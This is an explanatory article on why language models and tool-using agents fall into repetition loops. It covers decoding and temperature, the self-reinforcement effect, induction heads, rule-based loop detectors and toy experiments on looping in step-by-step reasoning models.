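# Repetition Loops in Language Models and Cycles Among Preferred Options

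## What does it mean for a language model or an agent to be stuck in a loop?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Sometimes it gets stuck and repeats the same sentence until an outside limit stops it. Agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web search or a command line, can also get stuck. An agent may run the same search ten times, or undo a change, redo it and undo it again. People call all of these loops, and they look similar, but they can have different causes. Some come from the way a model generates text, in which a phrase that has already appeared several times becomes more likely to appear again. Others could come from an agent's choices, if it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and so ends up back where it started.

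### How a model produces text

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a page of documentation for the company's Gemini models, a token is about four characters long, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces the next token: the instructions, the question, any documents, and also the model's own output so far. From the context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The shop opens at", it might give "nine" a probability of 0.6, "ten" 0.3 and "noon" 0.1. (A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them with a probability close to zero at this point.)

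These probabilities don't yet settle which token comes out. A separate step picks one. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here "nine". The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

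$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=0.5$, this amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling, which raises the probability of "nine" from 0.6 to 0.78. The probability is 0.97 at $T=0.2$ and 0.47 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. When the temperature is set to exactly 0, Gemini takes the top token, though Google Cloud warns that there is still a little variation between runs.

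The chosen token then joins the context, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. Greedy decoding involves no chance, but that alone doesn't make a loop inevitable. A deterministic process repeats itself forever once it returns to exactly the same state, but the context grows by a token at every step, so the model never receives the same input twice until the text outgrows its maximum length. To loop before then, the model has to keep ranking the same sentence highest, whether the context holds one copy of it, two or fifty. Models are prone to this because each copy in the context tends to raise the probability of the next, which researchers call the self-reinforcement effect.

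Model providers know that low temperatures are associated with loops. Google Cloud suggests raising the temperature to at least 0.1 if a model "enters infinite generation", and it warns in its *Gemini 3 prompting guide* that temperatures below the default of 1.0 may lead to looping in Gemini 3 models. Users can no longer adjust the temperature of some newer models. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any temperature the user sets, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

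### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program puts the user's request and a list of available tools into the context and queries the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

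Engineers call this cycle the "agent loop". The name is confusing because an agent runs this cycle even when it is working normally, and being stuck in a loop is a fault that occurs within it.

The program normally only adds to the end of the context, so each old context is an exact prefix of the next one, as Bolin points out. The model therefore still has every earlier action and its result in context when it picks a new action, just as it has its earlier sentences when it writes the next one. But when a Codex conversation gets too long, the program replaces it with a shorter stand-in. An agent can then lose part of the record of what it has done, and may repeat those actions.

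### Preferences that run in a circle

Roughly, an agent prefers one option to another if it is disposed to choose that option when both are available, because of what the option is like or what it leads to. Someone who always takes the left-hand door out of habit has no preference between the rooms behind the doors, because the rooms don't affect the choice.

Preferences usually form an order with a top choice. They are cyclic when someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Cycles can easily arise from comparisons that each look sensible. Suppose a traveller compares three hotels on price, room size and distance from the station, and prefers whichever of two hotels is better on two of the three criteria. C is the cheapest, then B, then A. B has the largest rooms, then A, then C. A is nearest to the station, then C, then B. So the traveller prefers B to A for its price and room size, C to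 B for its price and distance, and A to C for its room size and distance. No hotel is best overall, and a traveller who always switches to the preferred hotel will keep cycling through all three.

### Three traces

Here are three invented traces. In each the first five steps are enough to see where things are going.

| Step | A model writing a shop notice | An agent managing a hotel booking | An agent looking for an invoice |
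|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop opens at nine. | Holds A. Swaps it for B: cheaper, larger room. | Searches for "Hartley invoice March". No results. |
| 2 | The shop opens at nine. | Holds B. Swaps it for C: cheaper, nearer the station. | Searches for "Hartley invoice March". No results. |
| 3 | The shop opens at nine. | Holds C. Swaps it for A: larger room, nearer the station. | Searches for "Hartley invoice March". No results. |
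| 4 | The shop opens at nine. | Holds A. Swaps it for B: cheaper, larger room. | Searches for "Hartley invoice March". No results. |
| 5 | The shop opens at nine. | Holds B. Swaps it for C: cheaper, nearer the station. | Searches for "Hartley invoice March". No results. |

The shop notice repeats because the sentence fills the context, which makes the same sentence the most likely continuation. The model doesn't need to compare outcomes for this to happen. Real output can look very similar. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a contest problem about pairs of letters to OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Under greedy decoding, the model began sensibly, then started repeating that "the word is the two letters in order" and never stopped.

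The cause of the hotel agent's loop is also clear, because the example specifies it. The agent makes each swap because the new hotel is better than its current one by the traveller's two-out-of-three rule. It needs to know only which hotel it holds now, so earlier swaps play no part.

The invoice agent is the hard case, and real agents do behave this way. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes an excerpt in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It ran the same search for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not yet marked that server as visited. Such repetition could have several causes. The calls already in the transcript may make another identical call more likely, much as with the shop notice. The program may have cut the earlier searches out of the context.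 The agent may expect the answer to change, which would be reasonable if the invoice could arrive at any minute, or the user may have told it to keep trying. Or the agent may actually prefer searching again to everything else it could do, such as asking the user for help. That would be a preference, but not a cyclic one, because a single steady preference is enough to make the agent choose the same thing five times.

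The cause matters because an agent with cyclic preferences is the standard example of an incoherent agent, and others could exploit it by charging it a little for every swap (a money pump). A model stuck repeating a sentence about opening hours may have no relevant preference at all. Anyone who treats the five searches as a sign of incoherence first has to show what produced them.

### Detection rules

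Researchers and engineers mostly look for loops using rules that a program can apply to a log. These rules are based on what the model or agent did and don't explain why.

For plain text, Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appears in it at least 20 times. If the five words and the full stop of the shop notice are six units, a 30-gram spans five copies of the sentence, and the response first counts as looping at the 24th copy, provided overlapping matches count. The threshold is deliberately strict. When Pipis and colleagues tried 10-grams that appear 10 times, the share of responses counted as looping for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, rose from 4% to 49% under greedy decoding. They read responses that only the looser rule had picked out and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using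 the same formula for good reason. However, the strict rule can miss a model that repeats the same argument in different words.

For agents, Chen and colleagues compare actions together with their results. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the result, and let $\kappa$ be a function that removes differences of formatting, such as spacing or the order of the arguments. Each step then has a signature

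$$x_t=(\kappa(a_t),\,o_t)$$

and step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t=x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The two calls need not be consecutive, and a single looping action is enough to make the whole run a looping run. The same call with a new result does not count, which spares an agent that checks now and then whether a job has finished, provided the reply changes. Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage that the rule needs no diagnosis of what went wrong.

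Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report by government AI institutes from several countries, use a rule that ignores the results of an agent's actions. In tests on hacking puzzles, they recorded a "repetitive action" whenever an agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. They say such an agent is "stuck in a persistent logic loop" and cannot learn from feedback, but the rule can't support that claim. Their own example is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. This looks like a command in a text game, and if it is, going north three times may simply be the way to get somewhere. The rule of Chen and colleagues would not count these moves as a loop, as long as the game printed a new description each time.

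A companion rule in the same report has a similar problem. It compares the wording of an agent's consecutive reasoning steps and marks the reasoning as stagnant when the overlap exceeds 75%. Seah and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that announced, in the same words on two successive turns, that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. They call this kind of failure a cognitive loop. But an agent would also try to quit again if its first attempt had no effect, and the excerpt fits that explanation at least as well.

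Working software uses similar rules. OpenHands, an open platform for software-writing agents, has a detector that can halt an agent automatically. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* lists five patterns that trigger it, including the same action with the same result four times, the same action ending in an error three times, and two action-result pairs that alternate for six cycles. In a demonstration, the developers tell an agent to run the same file-listing command five times in a row. The detector reports the agent as stuck after the fourth, although the agent is doing what the user asked. OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection* describes a detector that by default treats two calls as the same when all their inputs match. Developers can relax this rule for a tool that they know "repeats harmlessly", but that judgement depends on why the calls repeat, which comparing inputs does not show.

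In the invented traces, the rules catch the invoice agent but mostly miss the hotel agent, whose preferences really are cyclic. Whatever the cause of its repetition, the invoice agent triggers Chen and colleagues' rule at its second search, Seah and colleagues' rule at its third, and the OpenHands detector at its fourth (if its stated reasoning is also the same each time, since OpenHands compares that too). The hotel agent never makes the same call twice in a row, and OpenHands doesn't list a rotation among three bookings as a pattern. Chen and colleagues' rule would catch it on the second booking of B, but only if the hotel's system returned exactly the same text as before, so a new confirmation number would be enough to hide the cycle.

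## Why does a repeated sentence become more likely to be repeated again?

A language model writes badly if it always takes the most probable continuation. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used the word "degeneration" for the resulting text, which is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, the opening words of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods for choosing tokens. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, got stuck 73.66% of the time, compared with 0.28% for human-written continuations.

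Drawing tokens at random from the full distribution cut the rate to 0.22%, but the text often made little sense. One continuation about stranded whales drifted to a nonexistent bird called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and draws from that set. At $p=0.95$, the text was much more coherent and only 0.36% of continuations got stuck.

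People don't always choose the most predictable word, so a model trained to predict human text writes unlike a human when it always takes its own best prediction. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. It was 12.38 for the human text and 1.50 for the greedy text. They suggest that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious.

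That explains why greedy text is dull, but not why it gets stuck in loops. Holtzman and colleagues also observed that each time they repeated a phrase in the context, the model gave the next repetition a higher probability. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones.

### The self-reinforcement effect

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested that observation systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, it repeated sentences such as "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. People almost never write like this. In the Wikipedia text, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

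Xu and colleagues measured how repetition changes token probabilities by writing the repetitions into the input instead of waiting for the model to loop. They took a sentence, added 100 repetitions after it, fed the whole text to the model and recorded the probability of every token. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

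Let the sentence have $L$ tokens, and let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of its token $l$ in the $n$-th repetition, with $n=0$ for the original. Xu and colleagues computed three measures for each $n$ and averaged them over the sentences:

- average token probability, $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l p_{n,l}$;
- the share of tokens whose probability has risen, so that $p_{n,l}>p_{0,l}$;
- the winner rate, which is the share of tokens whose probability has risen and which are now also the model's top choice.

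After a single earlier occurrence of a sentence, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable in all three collections. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off, a pattern called the self-reinforcement effect.

Sentences that were more probable at the start rose in probability faster as they were repeated, and reached a higher ceiling. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the sentences it writes have a high initial probability. It therefore tends to produce the sentences most prone to loop.

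Repeating the random strings also made them more probable, even though they have no grammar or meaning and the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. So the effect depends at least partly on the same tokens having appeared before in the same order, and it can't depend on the sentence being true or well written.

The effect also occurs in text that a model writes by itself, not only in pasted copies. *Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) measured it in text generated by GPT-2 XL, counting a run of four tokens as reinforced if it had occurred before and its average probability was now higher than last time. Under greedy decoding, 37.82% of all four-token runs were reinforced, against 1.71% under top-p sampling. These percentages also rise when a text simply contains more repetition, so they don't measure reinforcement alone.

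Speech models show a related effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) is about models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. Inserting the word more times made both models they tested say it more often.

### What has changed since GPT-2

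The models in the early experiments are now very old, and loops have become much rarer in everyday use, partly because models are larger. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) compared models of different sizes from Meta's OPT family under greedy decoding. Repetition fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then only slowly, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

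Training on examples of instructions and good responses can reduce repetition more, but the effect depends on the examples. Li and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate another one in it. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this share was 48% before such training and fell to 15% after training on Alpaca, a dataset with little repetition. Training instead on a dataset they had built from Wikipedia text, which contained about twice as much repetition as Alpaca, raised the share to 54%.

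Recent models still show the self-reinforcement effect. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) repeats the pasting experiment on eleven newer open models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, with up to 200 copies. The probabilities rise steeply over the first few copies, and in most of the models they are still rising slowly at the end. Larger recent models also loop occasionally. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in 2 out of 10 runs on a long Chinese task. Models seem to have changed mainly in how often they enter a loop, and much less in what they do once they are in one.

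### How long does a loop last?

The ceiling in the curves matters a great deal here, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a sentence has $L$ tokens, and each has probability $q$ of following the ones before it once the loop is established. The chance that the model writes one more full copy, when it samples from the full distribution, is

$$r=q^L$$

and the expected number of further copies before it breaks off is

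$$r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

For a ten-token sentence with $q=0.98$, $r$ is 0.82 and the model writes about 4.5 more copies on average. With $q=0.999$, $r$ is 0.99 and the average is about 99. So raising the probability of each token by about two percentage points makes the loop over twenty times as long.

Temperature acts on the same quantity. If the repeated token has only one alternative, a temperature of $T$ raises the original odds in its favour to the power $1/T$. A probability of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. At $T=0.5$ these become 2,401 to 1, and the average number of further copies rises from 4.5 to about 240. It would be higher still if several alternatives shared the remaining 2%. This may be part of why Google Cloud warns about low temperatures.

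Under greedy decoding, the loop continues as long as each token in the sentence remains the most probable choice at its position, however narrowly. If each of ten tokens has probability 0.6, sampling will reproduce the sentence about 0.6% of the time, while greedy decoding will reproduce it every time. The winner rate is therefore the relevant measure for greedy decoding. Greedy decoding may never leave the loop, although the text can still change course if another token becomes more probable as the context grows.

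Can a loop also last forever under sampling? Let $e_n$ be the chance of escaping during the $n$-th further copy. The chance of never escaping is

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)(1-e_3)\cdots$$

If the probabilities level off at a ceiling below 1, then $e_n$ settles at some positive number and this product goes to zero, so the loop eventually ends. The loop may still end even if $e_n$ shrinks steadily. With $e_n=1/(n+1)$, the chance of surviving $N$ copies is $1/(N+1)$, which also goes to zero. With $e_n=1/(n+1)^2$, however, the product tends to one half, so half of such loops would never end. In general, a loop can last forever only if the sum $e_1+e_2+e_3+\dots$ is finite and no single $e_n$ equals 1.

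All of this assumes that the model samples from the full distribution, and most systems don't. For the sentence whose tokens each have probability 0.98, top-p sampling with $p=0.95$ discards every token except the top one at each step, because that token alone reaches 0.95. The escape chance is then zero, and a loop that would have lasted 4.5 more copies on average continues until something outside stops it. According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, half of the test sentences reach this locked state after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. The same can happen with min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling partly to avoid loops, and it does make them much less likely to start, but it can make a loop permanent once it has run for a while.

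In practice, a loop only has to last until the output limit to seem endless, so a model can stay in one even if each token has a small chance of escape. After 200 copies, the median token's log-odds of being repeated range from 6 to 18 across the eleven models, which means an escape chance of between one in 400 and one in 66 million. With log-odds of 18 at every token, a model would almost never escape within a few thousand tokens. But models usually escape at the least certain token in the sentence, where the chance is higher than at the median token.

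### Training the effect away

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by further training, with a method they call DITTO. They build artificial texts that consist of one sentence repeated until the model's input is full, and penalise the model unless each repetition is less probable than the last. For token $l$ in repetition $n$, the penalty is

$$-\log\left(1-\left|\,p_{n,l}-\lambda\,p_{n-1,l}\right|\right)$$

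where the training treats $p_{n-1,l}$ as a fixed number. The penalty is zero when $p_{n,l}=\lambda\,p_{n-1,l}$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the value they used for open-ended text, a token at 0.8 should fall to 0.4 in the next copy, then to 0.2, then to 0.1. Half of the training steps used these texts and the other half ordinary text, so that the model would still learn to repeat a name or a set phrase where that is right.

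After this training, all three measures in the pasting test dropped quickly as the number of copies increased, whereas they had kept rising in models trained with two earlier methods against repetition. The model also became slightly better at predicting real text. But when Xu and colleagues limited the artificial texts to 150 tokens, the repetition effect gradually returned in longer texts, so the model had not simply learned that repetition is bad.

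The improvement in actual output was more modest. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, but the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell only from 44% to 22%. The four-word figure for human text is 1.1%. In Li and colleagues' own comparison with GPT-2, DITTO lowered this figure only from 33% to 28%. Suppressing the reinforcement of whole sentences evidently still leaves many shorter repetitions.

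### Why do models learn to copy?

If training can remove the effect, why does ordinary training produce it? Loops are very rare in the training text, so it is hard to explain the effect as models imitating them.

Li and colleagues think the cause is ordinary repetition in the training text. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, divided each dataset into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

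That correlation could reflect other differences between the texts, so they also ran an experiment. During training, they randomly hid repeated word sequences from the model, which often prevented it from using them to predict later words. On the Wikipedia data, this cut duplicate two-word sequences in the output from 47% to 10%, compared with 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words only reduced them to 38%, so hiding words in general is unlikely to explain the result.

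The intervention raised the model's perplexity on real text from 22 to 28, meaning that it predicted the text less well. This suggests that models learn to repeat because earlier words are useful evidence about later ones. An article on the collars of army generals, for example, will mention generals, buttons and rows repeatedly. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions of such topic words from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability of the later mentions dropped noticeably. Hiding the earlier uses of repeated grammatical words made no difference.

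Li and colleagues conclude that repetition in the data is the fundamental cause, and that self-reinforcement is only a by-product. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because a model that has no access to earlier occurrences during training can't learn to copy them. The result fits just as well with the explanation that a copying mechanism inside the model causes the repetition. Both explanations could be true, since repetition in the data can be what makes the mechanism develop.

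The best-known candidate for such a mechanism is the induction head. An attention head is a component that lets the model use information from earlier positions in the context when it processes the current one. Suppose the context reads "The shop opens at nine. The shop opens at". In an early layer, one head adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of "nine" records that it follows "at". In a later layer, when the model processes the final "at", the induction head gives most weight to the position of "nine" because it follows an earlier "at". This raises the probability of "nine" as the next token.

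This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it works as well on random tokens as on "Marie Curie", as Xu and colleagues' results with random strings would suggest. The procedure may also explain why the effect grows. Each earlier copy of the sentence adds another position that points to "nine", so other evidence about the next token has less and less influence.

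It is less clear how much of the effect comes from these heads in a large model. Researchers worked out the two-step circuit in a two-layer toy model, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. Some direct evidence does link the mechanism to the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites a finding by Aoyama and Wilcox that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form.

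### What gets a loop started?

Copying explains why a loop continues, but copying alone doesn't explain why it starts, because models copy all the time without getting stuck. One proposal is that as a model runs out of knowledge, new text becomes less probable, until copying is the most likely continuation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Ivgi and colleagues that varied the size and training of models. As uncertainty grew in the course of a text, the models went from correct facts to invented ones, then to degenerate text, and finally to word-for-word repetition.

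This can be consistent with the high probabilities inside a loop, because the model may be very uncertain just before the loop and almost certain three copies later.

Loops may also start in more than one way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops with identical wording but different beginnings. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, 16,000 sentence openings written by people. Under greedy decoding, 82% of these led to repetition. For each loop, they made a second prompt that contained only the repeated passage, written twice. This prompt produced the same loop every time.

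After the natural text, the model gave the repeated passage a high probability from the first copy. Without that text, the probability started much lower and jumped once there were two copies. Two attention heads favoured the repeated tokens in both conditions, most strongly when the context contained two copies. Nearly all heads contributed a little in the natural loops, while in the loops from the bare passage a few heads contributed most of the effect and some favoured a token that would have broken the loop.

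Mahaut and Franzon take this to show that partly separate mechanisms can produce the same repetition. That may be right, but some of the difference comes from the experiment's design. The natural prompts gave the model a topic, and they selected these prompts because they led to loops, so a high probability at the start is not surprising. They also only measured which tokens each head favoured. Switching heads off would have been a better test of what the heads cause. The two conditions became more alike in later copies, which would fit loops starting for different reasons and then continuing through copying.

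### Can one neuron fix it?

The Gemma 4 models, a family of open models from Google, are a good recent example because they loop at ordinary sampling settings. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked four of them for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of the television series *The Wire*. Across all eight prompts, about one run in ten looped. The highest loop rate was 87.5% (7 of 8 runs), for the smallest model on the constellations. An earlier version of the paper from June 2026, *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, reported rates as high as 95%.

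In a typical failure, the smallest model listed 47 constellations more or less correctly and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41. The numbers in front kept going up, so the model was continuing the list and repeating only the name, rather than copying a fixed string. The loop also started late in the list, about where one would expect a small model to run out of names, as the fallback account predicts.

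Lazaridis and colleagues looked for neurons that support the loops. Each neuron computes a single number and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the model's internal state. In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's contribution reduced the loops from 13 to 0 in 128 runs. However, they had chosen the neuron using those same prompts and random seeds. On 96 new runs, the edit prevented five loops but caused three new ones, reducing the total only from 6 to 4. Fewer runs also came to a natural end.

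Larger edits worked better. The best ones changed two neurons in the smallest model, three in the next, and 1,062 in the largest. In the fourth model, the best edit changed three "experts", blocks of neurons that the model switches on only for some tokens. Across all four models, these edits reduced the number of loops in 384 new runs from 46 to 12. In three of the models, they left fewer loops than any of five random edits of the same size, at least in some settings. But all of those loops came from rewordings of the original prompts. Two new lists, the US states and the chemical elements, produced no loops with or without the edits, so it's hard to tell how far the benefit extends. The ranking of neurons also changed a lot from one looping run to the next, and Lazaridis and colleagues don't claim to have found a general loop circuit.

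The usual remedy for repetition is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared, whether or not repeating it would be right. At a strong setting, the penalty ruined 22 of one model's 30 attempts to write a long program. After using the correct command `writeln!` several times, the model switched to `writable!`, which doesn't exist.

The edits helped least when the model lacked the knowledge to answer. When allowed 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the largest model often got stuck on the title of a single episode, and in one run it wrote "I am looping" before trying the list again. In 48 such runs, the edit reduced exact loops from 24 to 10, but the number of runs in which the model kept correcting itself up to the token limit rose from 6 to 26. Training a small Qwen model on pairs of better and worse continuations at the point where a loop begins had a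 similar outcome. It removed the detected repetition from all 181 responses that had contained it, but 113 of them still ran to the token limit.

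## What starts a loop in a model that reasons step by step?

Copying was probably not the only problem with the Qwen responses that never finished. What starts a loop (its onset) is a separate question from what keeps it going (its persistence). The self-reinforcement effect explains persistence well, but it explains onset less well because it requires an existing repetition.

Much of the research on how loops start is about reasoning models. Even their normal output often returns to an earlier point, because they try an approach, check it and start again as they write out their reasoning.

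### Loops on hard problems

Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in 4%. The smaller model was distilled from the larger one, meaning that its developers trained it on text the larger model had written. Since the larger model rarely loops, imitating it can't by itself explain why the smaller one loops so often, so Pipis and colleagues suspect that the smaller model learned imperfectly from that text.

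Loops were also more common on hard problems, with a reported rate of 51% of responses, compared with 13% on easy ones. For each model, the hard problems were the five it solved least often at a temperature of 0.8, and the easy ones were the five it solved most often. Two models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family were an exception and looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

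In a small experiment that compares student and teacher more directly, Pipis and colleagues cut the student's text on the problem about pairs of letters where the final loop began and let both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for key ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one of these ideas in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in only 1 of the student's. Both models continued from the same text, so the difference must come from what each had learned.

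The context can also trap a model that would have avoided the loop. In another problem, the student was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, and derived the same contradiction five more times. It eventually moved on, but later got permanently stuck repeating a line of sums. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake every time. When it took over inside the final loop, all its greedy continuations looped as well. This is a single example, and the teacher may have had weaknesses of its own at that point, but it shows that what starts a loop can differ from what keeps it going.

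### When going back is easier than going on

Pipis and colleagues built a toy task to study how a model could start to loop after learning from text that makes steady progress. In the task, a start node leads to a root node, from which $n$ paths branch out, and one of them ends at a goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a scrambled list of the connections, and has to write out a walk from the start to the goal. In the training examples, each step of the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning to the start represents a reasoning model restating the problem or beginning again.

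A model that learned these probabilities exactly would never loop under greedy decoding, because the step with probability 0.7 is the most likely one at every node. But the root is harder to learn than the nodes along a path, which have only one way forward. The root has $n$, and to find the right one the model has to trace the path back from the goal through the scrambled list.

Suppose the model can't do this. It can still learn how often walks go back, but it can't tell the paths apart, so it has to give each of them the same probability $q$. If $q_0$ is its probability of going back and $p$ is the true one, its average training loss is

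$$-p\log q_0-(1-p)\log q,\qquad\text{where } q_0+nq=1$$

The loss is lowest when the probability of going back is $q_0=p$ and the probability of each of the $n$ paths is $q=(1-p)/n$. With $p=0.3$ and five paths, going back has probability 0.3, while the paths split the remaining 0.7 and get 0.14 each. Greedy decoding therefore goes back to the start, moves to the root again and faces the same choice. Three paths would be enough to cause this loop, since each would get about 0.23.

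Going back is more likely than any single way forward because there is only one way to go back, whereas the probability of going forward is split between options that the model can't distinguish. Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", but the derivation doesn't involve any aim or attitude to risk.

They then trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the task with five paths. When the paths were long, its greedy walks often bounced between the start and the root. Only 5.48% reached the goal, although picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the paths were shorter, the network learned which path to take and didn't loop. Smaller networks looped even on short paths. In a version with more node labels, a 12-layer network never went back from the root under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer network went back about 10 times per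 walk and a 1-layer network about 53 times.

(These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the toy models for it after a reader, Taehyun Kim, pointed out an error in the training set-up, so some figures in earlier versions are out of date.)

A higher temperature gets the walk away from the root, but it doesn't help the model identify the right path. In a variant whose training walks also explored some wrong paths, the network's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard temperature as a stopgap when learning errors are this large.

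### When small errors persist

Loops can also start when nothing in the task is hard to learn. In a second version, the training walk picks one of the five paths at random and follows it to the end. If the goal isn't there, the walk returns to the start and tries again, so the correct probability of each path is 0.2 at every visit to the start. The network learned probabilities close to this, with small errors that made some paths slightly more likely than others.

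When the model samples, errors of this size hardly matter, and about 99% of walks reached the goal. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable path, and the same path tended to remain the most probable from one visit to the next. The most-visited path in each walk received 11.84 visits on average, and only 44% of walks reached the goal. If the most probable path had changed at random between visits, the walk would still have found the goal after five tries on average.

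The network seems to consistently favour certain paths in a given graph, in addition to any copying of earlier choices in its context. To check whether copying was the only cause, Pipis and colleagues also looked at the path that the network ranked second. Between one visit to the root and the next, the top-ranked path stayed the same in 80.46% of cases and the second-ranked path in 60.29%. If the network ranked the paths at random each time, the second-ranked path would stay the same in only about 20% of cases. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path, so the previous visit doesn't add a copy of it to the context that could raise its probability.

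The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The top-ranked path changes in about a fifth of cases, so a path that is now second may have been first at an earlier visit, and the network may already have taken it. Counting only paths the network had never taken would be a stricter test. Copying may also be part of why the top-ranked path is more stable. The comparison uses only the model's probabilities, so one could also try it on an agent's choices.

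The disposition is weak enough for training to override it. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks, lowering a path's probability by 0.1 after a walk had tried it. After this training, the greedy walks never took the same path twice, and all reached the goal.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) need something similar for their theory of how models search for a solution, presented in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. In the theory, a step becomes less likely each time the model identifies it as wrong. They also have to assume that the model never resumes from such a step, because otherwise it could loop forever. The student that kept deriving the same contradiction did roughly what this assumption rules out.

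A failed attempt can make a model more likely to try the same thing again. In a further variant with ten paths, the training walks choose the correct path with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Suppose the network can't distinguish any of the paths until it has tried one. After it tries one of those four and fails, it can distinguish that path from the rest and give it its training probability, 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875 equally, about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding picks the failed path again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their network's behaviour. The network's most-visited path received 16.89 visits on average, and only 15% of greedy walks reached the goal.

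### How a loop tightens

None of these loops needs self-reinforcement to continue. In the first toy task, the probability of going back to the start stayed about the same or drifted down over repeated visits, and greedy decoding alone kept the loop going. Real models behave differently. In two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the top token's probability was unremarkable when the final loop began and then climbed towards 1.

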